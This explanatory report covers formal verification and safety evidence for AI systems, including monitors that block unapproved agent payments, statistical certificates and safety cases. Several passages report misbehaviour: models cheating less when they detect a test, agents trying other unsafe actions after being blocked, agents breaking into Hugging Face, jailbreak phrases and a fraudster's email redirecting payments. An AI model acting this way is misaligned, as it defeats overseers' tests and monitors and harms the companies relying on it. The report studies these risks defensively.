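The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes an input to the library and calls some of its functions. Such testing supports the claim that no input tried so far causes a crash. Anthropic and Theorem replaced this with the claim that no input under 64 megabytes does, which covers more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

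Claude proved "no crash" for 239 fuzz-test entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "no crash" means the program exits normally, without a memory-safety error or failed assertion. A program makes a memory-safety error if, for example, it writes outside the memory reserved for its data, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a check that stops the program if a condition is false.

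Assertions can make the result much stronger. *Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the method OSS-Verify, gives the example of an entry point that compresses its input, decompresses the output and compares it with the original. If that comparison can never fail, the library never corrupts data by compressing and then decompressing it.

The proofs are about compiled programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, so they do not depend on the compiler. They do rely on a formal description of what each RISC-V instruction does and how Linux responds to a program's requests. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a theorem prover, and Rocq's small core checked them.

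A program of about 18,000 instructions needed a proof of about 600,000 lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is about 33 lines per instruction, and the proofs total about 180 million lines. The work took a few weeks, whereas the seL4 proof took 11 person-years, though the seL4 theorem establishes much more than the absence of kernel crashes. The main expense is now computing. *Pre-QED* lists the cost of the tokens needed to generate proofs as the first thing to improve, followed by reusing proofs when several programs depend on the same code.

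While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, and wrote fixes for them. One bug in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, made the program write past the end of a memory buffer on certain inputs. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies only to the repaired version, not to older copies still in use. Some attempts failed. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications it could not prove, along with proofs for the targets that needed no changes, and has invited others to check them.

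The guarantee has several limits. Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and contains all its library code instead of loading some of it at the start. OpenNET notes that the proofs don't cover problems caused by multiple threads, code loaded at run time or faulty hardware. In addition, most laptops and servers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. The processor limit may not last long, because eight days later *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a similar end-to-end proof for a program on x86, the design used in most PCs.

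The entry points are a more lasting problem. A proof covers exactly the calls its entry point makes. If the test gives libexpat a whole file at once and a browser feeds it the file in pieces, the proof doesn't cover the browser's use of libexpat. *Pre-QED* suggests that programs written for testing may not suit verification. Not crashing is also a weak requirement. An XML reader that ignored its input and returned nothing would meet it, unless an assertion checked the output.

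Claude met a more demanding specification for zlib, a compression method used in the Linux kernel. The proof shows that the kernel's code follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. But the Python most people use is CPython, which is a program and not a mathematical definition. The researchers therefore compared the new interpreter with CPython by testing rather than proof, running both on 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed for 99.95 per cent of the programs, and the roughly 850 differences were all in known edge cases.

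### What the larger proofs rest on

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code that handles encryption for the Signal messaging app. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Another is that a conversation becomes secure again after such a theft. The proofs apply to the unmodified code as it runs on the processor.

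One agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and a team of other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if the core of the Lean theorem prover verified it against the approved specification. An agent therefore couldn't make its task easier by adding an assumption, as the model could in the bank example.

The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, and a mistake in those lines could make the theorems misleading. They are 250 times shorter than the proofs, but still about three times as long as the C code of the seL4 kernel.

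Such mistakes do occur. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The proof has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the system. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash it, and a bug in the formal description of the RISC-V processor, on which the theorems depend. If nobody had noticed the latter, part of the proof could have been about a processor that behaves differently from real ones.

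jmason.ie (2026) reports on a search for errors in code verified with Lean. Claude and a testing program had great difficulty finding any, and the two they found were both outside the proofs. One allowed an attacker to make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the supporting software that the proofs assumed to be correct. Verification had clearly improved the code, but the remaining bugs were in the places where nobody had proved anything.

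A specification can also be irrelevant to the danger people have in mind. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) presents 22 machine-checked theorems about parts of liblzma, a compression library. Agents wrote the proofs, while people controlled the specifications. Liblzma became notorious in 2024 because an attacker had hidden a backdoor in the released version. Malicious code can use memory correctly, so a proof of memory safety would not have ruled out the backdoor.

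Cryptography suits this approach especially well because published standards define exactly what each algorithm must compute. Few other programs have such precise standards. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written entirely by language models, has versions of its algorithms for six processor designs. Proofs show that each version computes the right result and that its running time doesn't depend on secret data, which an attacker could otherwise learn by timing it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but warns that people mean very different things when they call a system formally verified.

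### How often models write the right specification

AI is now good at proving theorems about software once somebody else has stated them. *RAIN* (2026), an agent that writes proofs for Rocq, proved 95.8 per cent of the theorems in one collection and 90.3 per cent in another. A sample of results suggests that general-purpose coding agents do about as well but cost more.

Results for specifications are harder to interpret. ScienceToStartup summarizes an evaluation in which Claude Code wrote specifications for the problems in the CLEVER benchmark. Its specifications were "arguably valid" for 98.8 per cent of the problems, but only 81.3 per cent also passed the benchmark's scoring.

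That scoring requires a proof that the new specification is equivalent to a reference version. It would catch the missing condition in the bank example, because a specification that allows negative amounts isn't equivalent to one that forbids them. But it can also reject a reasonable specification. If a problem asks for the largest number in a list and doesn't mention empty lists, one sensible specification might require an error and another a zero, and the two wouldn't be equivalent. The true success rate on these problems is therefore probably between the two figures.

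A company that commissions new software has no reference version to compare with. Benchmark problems are also short and self-contained, whereas a bank's rules about transfers may be spread over contracts, laws and the memories of its staff, so the success rate there is probably lower.

Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, had a model describe part of Anthropic's software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't show the code is correct. The model wrote both the formal description of the code and the properties to prove. If the description differs from the code, a valid proof may not apply to the program that runs. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts,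 but the bank example shows that their reasoning is correct.

### The server that runs the model

A language model's weights do nothing until a server loads them, runs the network on a customer's text and sends back the reply. The server is ordinary software, so engineers can write rules for it:

| Rule for the server | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| It loads exactly the weights the developer approved | Customers use an altered network |
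| It calculates the probabilities correctly and samples from them | Replies the network rarely gives become common |
| One customer's text never affects another customer's reply | Alice receives part of Bob's conversation |
| No reply leaves before the filter has checked it | The server skips the filter when it is busy |

The server can check the weights by calculating a short fingerprint of the file and comparing it with the approved one. This check matters for all other evidence about the model, because test results for one set of weights may not apply to another.

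The rule about customers requires comparing two runs. Suppose Alice sends the same text in both, the server makes the same random draws for her, and only Bob's text differs. Alice must then get the same reply in both runs. A recording of one run can't show a violation, because nobody can tell from it what Alice would have received if Bob had written something else.

This rule can fail for a harmless reason. Servers often process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the server adds numbers. A different order can change the rounding, which occasionally leads to a different token. Engineers could keep the order constant, which may make the server slower, or write a weaker rule that allows for rounding.

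A server also has to protect the weights from theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for data centres meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. It divides the system into separate parts that communicate through formally verified protocols. It also uses data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. As with the helicopter that ran on seL4, the aim is to stop an attacker who controls one part from reaching the others.

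Verifying all the software on such a server would be much harder than verifying a compression library. A language model runs on many processors at once, while the proofs about the 123 libraries cover only single-threaded programs. The xv6 proof covers memory shared between processors, so the difficulty is probably scale.

A complete proof of a server's correctness guarantees only that it runs the network faithfully. The bank's assistant that discloses another customer's account number at least 16 per cent of the time would still do so on such a server. The proof would rule out a server fault as the cause.

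### A rule for an agent's payments

An agent's actions are easier to specify than its words because each one is a call to a software tool, with a name and some values. Suppose a company's agent handles invoices, and a manager must approve every payment. The rule is

G(pay → O approved)

where O again means "at some time up to now". Both "pay" and "approved" refer to a particular invoice and amount. A monitor between the agent and its tools keeps a list of approvals and checks each call before it takes effect:

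| Step | What the agent tries to do | Approvals on the list | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice 17, for £400 | None | Allow |
| 2 | Pay £400 for invoice 17 | None | Block |
| 3 | Ask the manager to approve £400 for invoice 17 | None | Allow; the manager approves |
| 4 | Pay £4,000 for invoice 17 | Invoice 17, £400 | Block |
| 5 | Pay £400 for invoice 17 | Invoice 17, £400 | Allow |
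| 6 | Pay £400 for invoice 17 again | Invoice 17, £400 | Allow |

The last decision is correct under the rule, since an approval did come earlier, but the company pays twice. The rule should require an approval that the agent hasn't used yet:

G(pay → P(¬pay S approved))

Here, P means "at the previous moment", and S means "since". The formula says that whenever the agent pays, there must have been an earlier approval, with no such payment since. To enforce this, the monitor removes each approval from the list once the agent has used it, and so blocks step 6.

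A proof that the monitor works needs an invariant, which is that the list contains exactly the agent's unused approvals. This is true at the start, when the list is empty. It stays true because each new approval adds an entry and each payment removes the one it uses. Since the monitor allows only payments that match an approval on the list, every payment obeys the rule, whatever the model writes.

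The proof assumes that every payment goes through the monitor and that only the approval software can add to the list. If the agent could record approvals itself, the rule would be worthless. The proof can't show that the invoice is genuine or that the manager read it before approving it.

A monitor can enforce this rule because it is a safety property, but it can't enforce "the agent eventually pays every approved invoice" in the same way. If the task ends with an approved invoice unpaid, the monitor can report the violation, but there is no action to block.

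### Translating a company's rules

Most companies write their rules in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into a formal language. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which language models translated descriptions into PDDL, a language that defines each action by its preconditions and effects. Only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning.

A translation can be grammatical and still be wrong. For the action "pay an invoice", approval should be a precondition and payment an effect. If a model lists both as effects, paying an invoice also approves it. A planning program would accept this definition and produce plans that pay invoices before they are approved.

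These rates are far below Claude's results on CLEVER, but the tasks differ. The PDDL results were also published in 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do. A company would still need to check each translation, because one wrong rule can undermine all the proofs that use it.

### What blocking costs

A blocked action does no harm, but the agent still has a task to finish. Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the safe success rate:

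safe success rate = tasks completed correctly without breaking a rule / all tasks

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 25 of those 60. Its safe success rate is 35 per cent. If a monitor blocks every violation and the agent gives up each time, the agent completes 35 tasks and the rate stays at 35 per cent. The monitor has prevented 25 violations, but the rate rises only if the agent finds a safe way to finish some of the blocked tasks.

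Published results differ greatly depending on which of these researchers measure. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. In another study, agents used software tools to handle transactions in the τ-Bench tests. Blocking stopped 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues attribute this low completion rate to agents responding to a block by trying something else unsafe, and call the loss the verifier tax. This loss may shrink as agents improve, since more capable agents should be better at finding a permitted way to finish.

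A block can also come too late. Suppose an agent has £800 to book a trip. It buys a non-refundable flight for £700, which the monitor allows, and then finds that the cheapest hotel costs £150. The monitor blocks the hotel booking, so the agent never exceeds the budget, but the traveller has a flight and nowhere to stay. A robot's shield can avoid such dead ends because it works backwards from a map of what each action leads to, which a monitor that only records past actions doesn't have.

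Checking the whole plan before the agent starts would catch this problem. Of the 38 studies in the survey, 15 check plans in advance, eight check actions as they happen and six examine the record afterwards. But most methods that check in advance need a fixed workflow, and agents are useful largely because they can choose their next step based on what they have just found.

The evidence for all these figures is weak. Dantas and colleagues graded the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a system developed for medical research, and rated two "moderate" and seven "very low". A "very low" rating means that further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers. Each of those seven claims rests on one or two studies in a narrow area, and the verifier tax rests on a single study.

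One person selected the survey's studies. When three of its authors later repeated the search, they agreed on ten eligible studies that the original search had missed and judged three of the included ones to be out of scope. The figures are therefore better treated as examples of what can happen than as estimates for agents in general.

Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the most important open problems. For some tasks, engineers can already partly do this by delaying irreversible actions. The travel agent could reserve a flight and a hotel without paying, and the monitor could check the total before confirming both. This works only if the airline and the hotel accept reservations without payment, and it doesn't work for emails, which can't be taken back once sent.

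## Judging a safety claim when a full proof is not available

Suppose a vendor offers a company an agent that pays invoices and answers suppliers' emails, and calls it "provably safe". The vendor has a machine-checked proof about a monitor like the one in the previous section, which lets a payment through only if a manager has approved it. The company has to decide whether that proof justifies the claim.

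### Questions to ask about a proof

Six questions are usually enough to find out what a proof covers. The answers here come from the invented vendor:

| Question | Vendor's answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the theorem state? | Every payment matches an unused approval for the same invoice and amount | It covers none of the agent's emails |
| Which version does it cover? | Version 2.1 of the monitor | The vendor now sells version 2.4, which also handles refunds |
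| Which inputs does it cover? | All payments through the bank's interface | The agent can also pay by card in a web browser |
| What does it assume? | Only the approval software can change the list of approvals | The agent's account has permission to edit the list |
| Who checked the specification? | The engineer who wrote it | It doesn't mention the supplier's account number |
| What monitors the assumptions? | Nothing | Nobody would notice if the agent gained new permissions |

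The missing account number may be the most dangerous of these faults. Suppose a manager approves £400 for invoice 17, and a fraudster then emails the agent to say that the supplier has changed banks. The agent tries to send the £400 to the fraudster's account, and the monitor allows the payment because it finds a matching approval. The payment rule in the previous section has the same gap. Someone who handles invoices every day would probably spot it sooner than a logician, so both should review the specification.

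The buyer can ask for the proof file and run the proof checker on it. The buyer then doesn't have to take the vendor's word about the theorem, but this check doesn't answer the other questions.

If the vendor fixed all these faults, it could truthfully claim that version 2.4 allows a payment only if a manager has approved the invoice, amount and account, provided that only the approval software can change the list. The buyer could accept that claim and still reject the claim that the agent is "provably safe", since the agent could tell a supplier something false or send confidential prices to the wrong person.

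The question about versions also applies to tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers see too little if they get only the final version of a model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside testers to have the same access as employees. It hopes to do this testing itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

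### What 10,000 successful tests show

No proof covers the agent's emails, so the buyer has to rely on tests. Suppose the vendor gives the agent 10,000 independent requests and finds no failures. If the agent fails with probability p on each request, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

If a system has a 0.01 per cent chance of failing each independent test, it has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, so a perfect score would be unsurprising. If the failure rate is 0.03 per cent, the chance of a perfect score is only 5 per cent. A perfect score therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

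A small rate can still mean many failures. These are the bounds for a service with 10 million similar requests a day:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. Whether 3,000 failures a day would be acceptable depends on how much harm each one does, since a clumsy sentence does far less harm than a payment to a fraudster.

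The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is, and selective reporting can undermine it. If 100 vendors each tested an agent with a failure rate of 0.03 per cent on 10,000 requests, about five would get a perfect score, and buyers might hear only from those five. A vendor could also correct the agent after each failure and repeat the same requests until it passed them all. The final score would then be weak evidence of how the agent handles new requests. The buyer should ask how many test runs there were and whether the last one used fresh requests.

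Someone also has to decide which replies count as failures. If an automatic grader misses one failure in five at random, a perfect score supports an upper bound of only 0.037 per cent on the failure rate. Statisticians can correct for such errors by comparing the grader's results with human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a method of this kind, but warns that any bias in the labels carries over to the certificate, and advises against relying on certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

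### When use differs from the tests

The bound applies to real use only if the test requests and the real ones come from the same source. Suppose the vendor tested the agent on English emails, but the company then opens an office in Portugal and a fifth of its requests arrive in Portuguese. If the agent fails on 1 per cent of those, its overall failure rate is at least 0.2 per cent, nearly seven times the bound.

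The tests also have to be independent. If the vendor made 10,000 requests by rewording 100 emails, and the agent handles every version of an email the same way, the test contains only 100 independent results and the bound is 3 per cent.

Attackers cause a harder problem because they study the agent before choosing their requests. Suppose one phrase always makes the agent reveal confidential prices and appears in one ordinary request in a million. A random sample of 10,000 requests has only a 1 per cent chance of including it. If someone publishes the phrase and it then appears in 1 per cent of requests, an agent that handles 10 million requests a day will reveal prices 100,000 times a day.

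Testers can include attacks in the sample. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) notes that the mathematics allows any mixture of prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, as long as the certification sample and the prompts in use are related in the way the theorem assumes. An attacker who invents a new kind of jailbreak changes the mixture. The paper adds that a change to the model, its sampling settings or the prompts also requires a new calculation. This is usually much less work than a new proof, because it needs only a fresh labelled sample.

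### Certificates for a defined set of prompts

If testers can't predict how people will use a model, they can define a set of prompts and limit their claim to that set. Gagandeep Singh's research group at the University of Illinois has issued such certificates for fairness and reading comprehension. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing them.

A certificate starts with a graph. For reading comprehension, its points can be people, places or diseases, and its links can be facts that connect them. A program picks a random path through the graph and turns it into a question. For example, a path from a novel to its author to the author's birthplace could become "Where was the author of this novel born?" The graph can yield far more questions than anyone could ask, and the program draws each one independently.

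Testers then give the model a random sample of the questions and count the acceptable answers. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns the count into a range for the true rate. If 45 of 50 answers were acceptable, the 95 per cent confidence range would be 78 to 97 per cent. With 450 out of 500, it would be about 87 to 92 per cent.

The same method works for whole conversations. Chaudhary and colleagues reproduce a design in which each point in the graph is a question meant to draw out harmful information, and links join questions with similar meanings. A path through the graph is a conversation that moves gradually between questions, and each new prompt includes the earlier exchanges. The conversation counts as a failure if any of the model's replies is harmful.

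Testers can check fairness by comparing a model's replies to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. Earlier work by the same research team added randomly chosen jailbreaks to these prompts, so its certificate covers the model's behaviour under a defined range of attacks.

Chaudhary and colleagues also applied their language to driving scenes, which they generated for Qwen-VL, a model that takes both images and text. In scenes with a right turn in the rain, it gave incorrect and unsafe answers at least 90 per cent of the time. Another model, Llava, sometimes advised driving ahead despite a barrier close in front of the car.

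The second subject was privacy. For each sampled prompt, they used BEAVER, which follows likely replies token by token, to bound the probability that the model reveals a private email address, then combined the results across prompts. With 95 per cent confidence, the language model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing an address under their adversarial prompts.

These results are strong evidence against using either model for this task. A good result would be weaker evidence in a model's favour, because the percentages depend on which prompts the graph can produce and how often. The 24 per cent figure, for instance, doesn't apply to ordinary users. A dedicated language lets an auditor read the program and see what it leaves out.

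A sample without failures also can't show whether any risk exists. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower bound on harm is then zero. The upper bound still depends on the sample's size, as it did for the agent's 10,000 requests.

A system that contains a language model can have a stronger guarantee than statistical certification. Chaudhary and colleagues call such certification the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed language models, which is plausible only for what a model writes. A proof that a monitor blocks unapproved payments covers every payment the monitor handles, while a certificate would allow for some exceptions.

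### Models that recognize tests

Even a test with perfectly chosen requests can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule once in 100,000 requests when it detects a test, and once in 100 otherwise. If it detects every test, it has about a 90 per cent chance of completing a 10,000-request test without breaking the rule. In real use, at 10 million requests a day, it would break the rule about 100,000 times a day.

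Awareness of being tested seems to affect what current models do. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. The evidence met the audit's threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a buyer can't adjust the test results to account for the effect.

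An experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one artificial task for this comparison and calls the results very tentative. They still give a buyer good reason to ask for results from real use.

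Monitoring can catch some agents that behave worse in use than in tests. Often, a second model reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies how well this works when it tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

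### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities and has one of the largest records of real use of any autonomous system. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in about 180 crashes with injuries, regardless of who was at fault, compared with about 1,020 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 82 per cent fewer overall, with reductions of 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles.

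For the comparison, Waymo gave more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also corrected for the estimated 32 per cent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It could not adjust for the time of day. Its cities get little snow, so the result doesn't show how well the cars drive in snow.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second figure varied from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where there was little data. The institute chose which crashes to count, but the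 mileage came from Waymo. *Rise of the machines*, the underlying study, limits its findings to the driverless vehicles it examined.

Together, these analyses strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these cities' streets. They can't support a claim about very rare events. At an average of 20 mph, 271.3 million miles would take about 14 million hours. Testing the earlier target of at most one death in a billion hours would require about three billion hours without a death.

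The comparison also leaves out freeways, because the human figures exclude them. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, saying that cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It had already halted freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

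The ban is consistent with the crash record. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closure on Highway 101 and the cars hit nothing, so the incident didn't add to the count of injury crashes. But a car among road workers is dangerous even if it misses them. Someone judging a driving record should therefore ask for figures on near misses and broken traffic rules as well as crashes, with separate figures for each type of road.

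The software also changed over those 271 million miles, and the newest release has driven only some of them. Waymo says it relies on approval guidelines and a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough. It doesn't use the record for that decision.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure. A main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

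For the company that wants an agent to pay its invoices, the main claim might be that the agent is safe enough for this job. With invented evidence, the smaller claims could be:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment matches a manager's approval | A machine-checked theorem about the monitor | Proof |
| The agent can't pay in any other way | A review of its permissions and two weeks of attacks by outside testers | Expert judgement and tests |
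| Managers reject false invoices | They rejected all 300 that testers mixed in with real ones | Statistics |
| The agent's emails don't mislead suppliers | Staff found no misleading ones in a random sample of 3,000 | Statistics |
| The company can bear the remaining losses | The finance director's assessment | Expert judgement |

The 300 rejected invoices put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the managers' error rate, but the true rate could be higher because managers who know about the test may look more carefully than usual. The monitor allows whatever a manager approves, so at a 1 per cent error rate, a company that receives 200 false invoices a year would still pay two of them on average. A second approver might reduce that figure, but a better proof wouldn't.

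Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to make for AI. Traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications and predictable components, but developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators often have no correct answers to check the system's outputs against, so they argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces, which may never have been certified either. An outside supplier can also change the model without the system owner's agreement.

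Their remedy is to keep updating the safety case as new test and monitoring results arrive. The table makes it easier to see what an update affects. If the supplier replaced the language model, the theorem about the monitor would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the model. The company could learn little about the new model from the old sample of 3,000 emails, so it would need a new sample. The outside testers would have to repeat their attacks too, since a more capable agent might find a way to pay that the old one missed.

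Safety cases leave a lot to judgement, and the people who write them usually want approval. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence against each claim and ask what result would have led the writers to withdraw it.

### What aviation accepts as formal evidence

In aviation, DO-333 gives detailed rules about how much of a safety argument can rely on proof. It was published in 2011 as a supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and lets a manufacturer use proofs in place of some of the reviews and tests that DO-178C would otherwise require.

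The manufacturer has to express the model and the property in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, use a sound method and justify why it is sound, and state and justify every assumption. If nobody independently checks a verification tool's output, the tool may also need to go through a formal qualification process.

A proof about source code doesn't automatically apply to the compiled program, so the manufacturer must either show that compiling preserves the proven property or obtain other evidence. If proofs replace tests, the manufacturer must also show that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond what they call for. Some tests on the real aircraft computer are still required.

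These conditions would exclude some of the results described earlier. Reluplex's proofs about the ACAS Xu networks would fail the soundness condition because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic. The proof about the company's payment monitor could come much closer, because the monitor is a short program with a written rule and engineers can trace each part of its code to that rule. They can't do the same for the language model that writes the emails, since no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.
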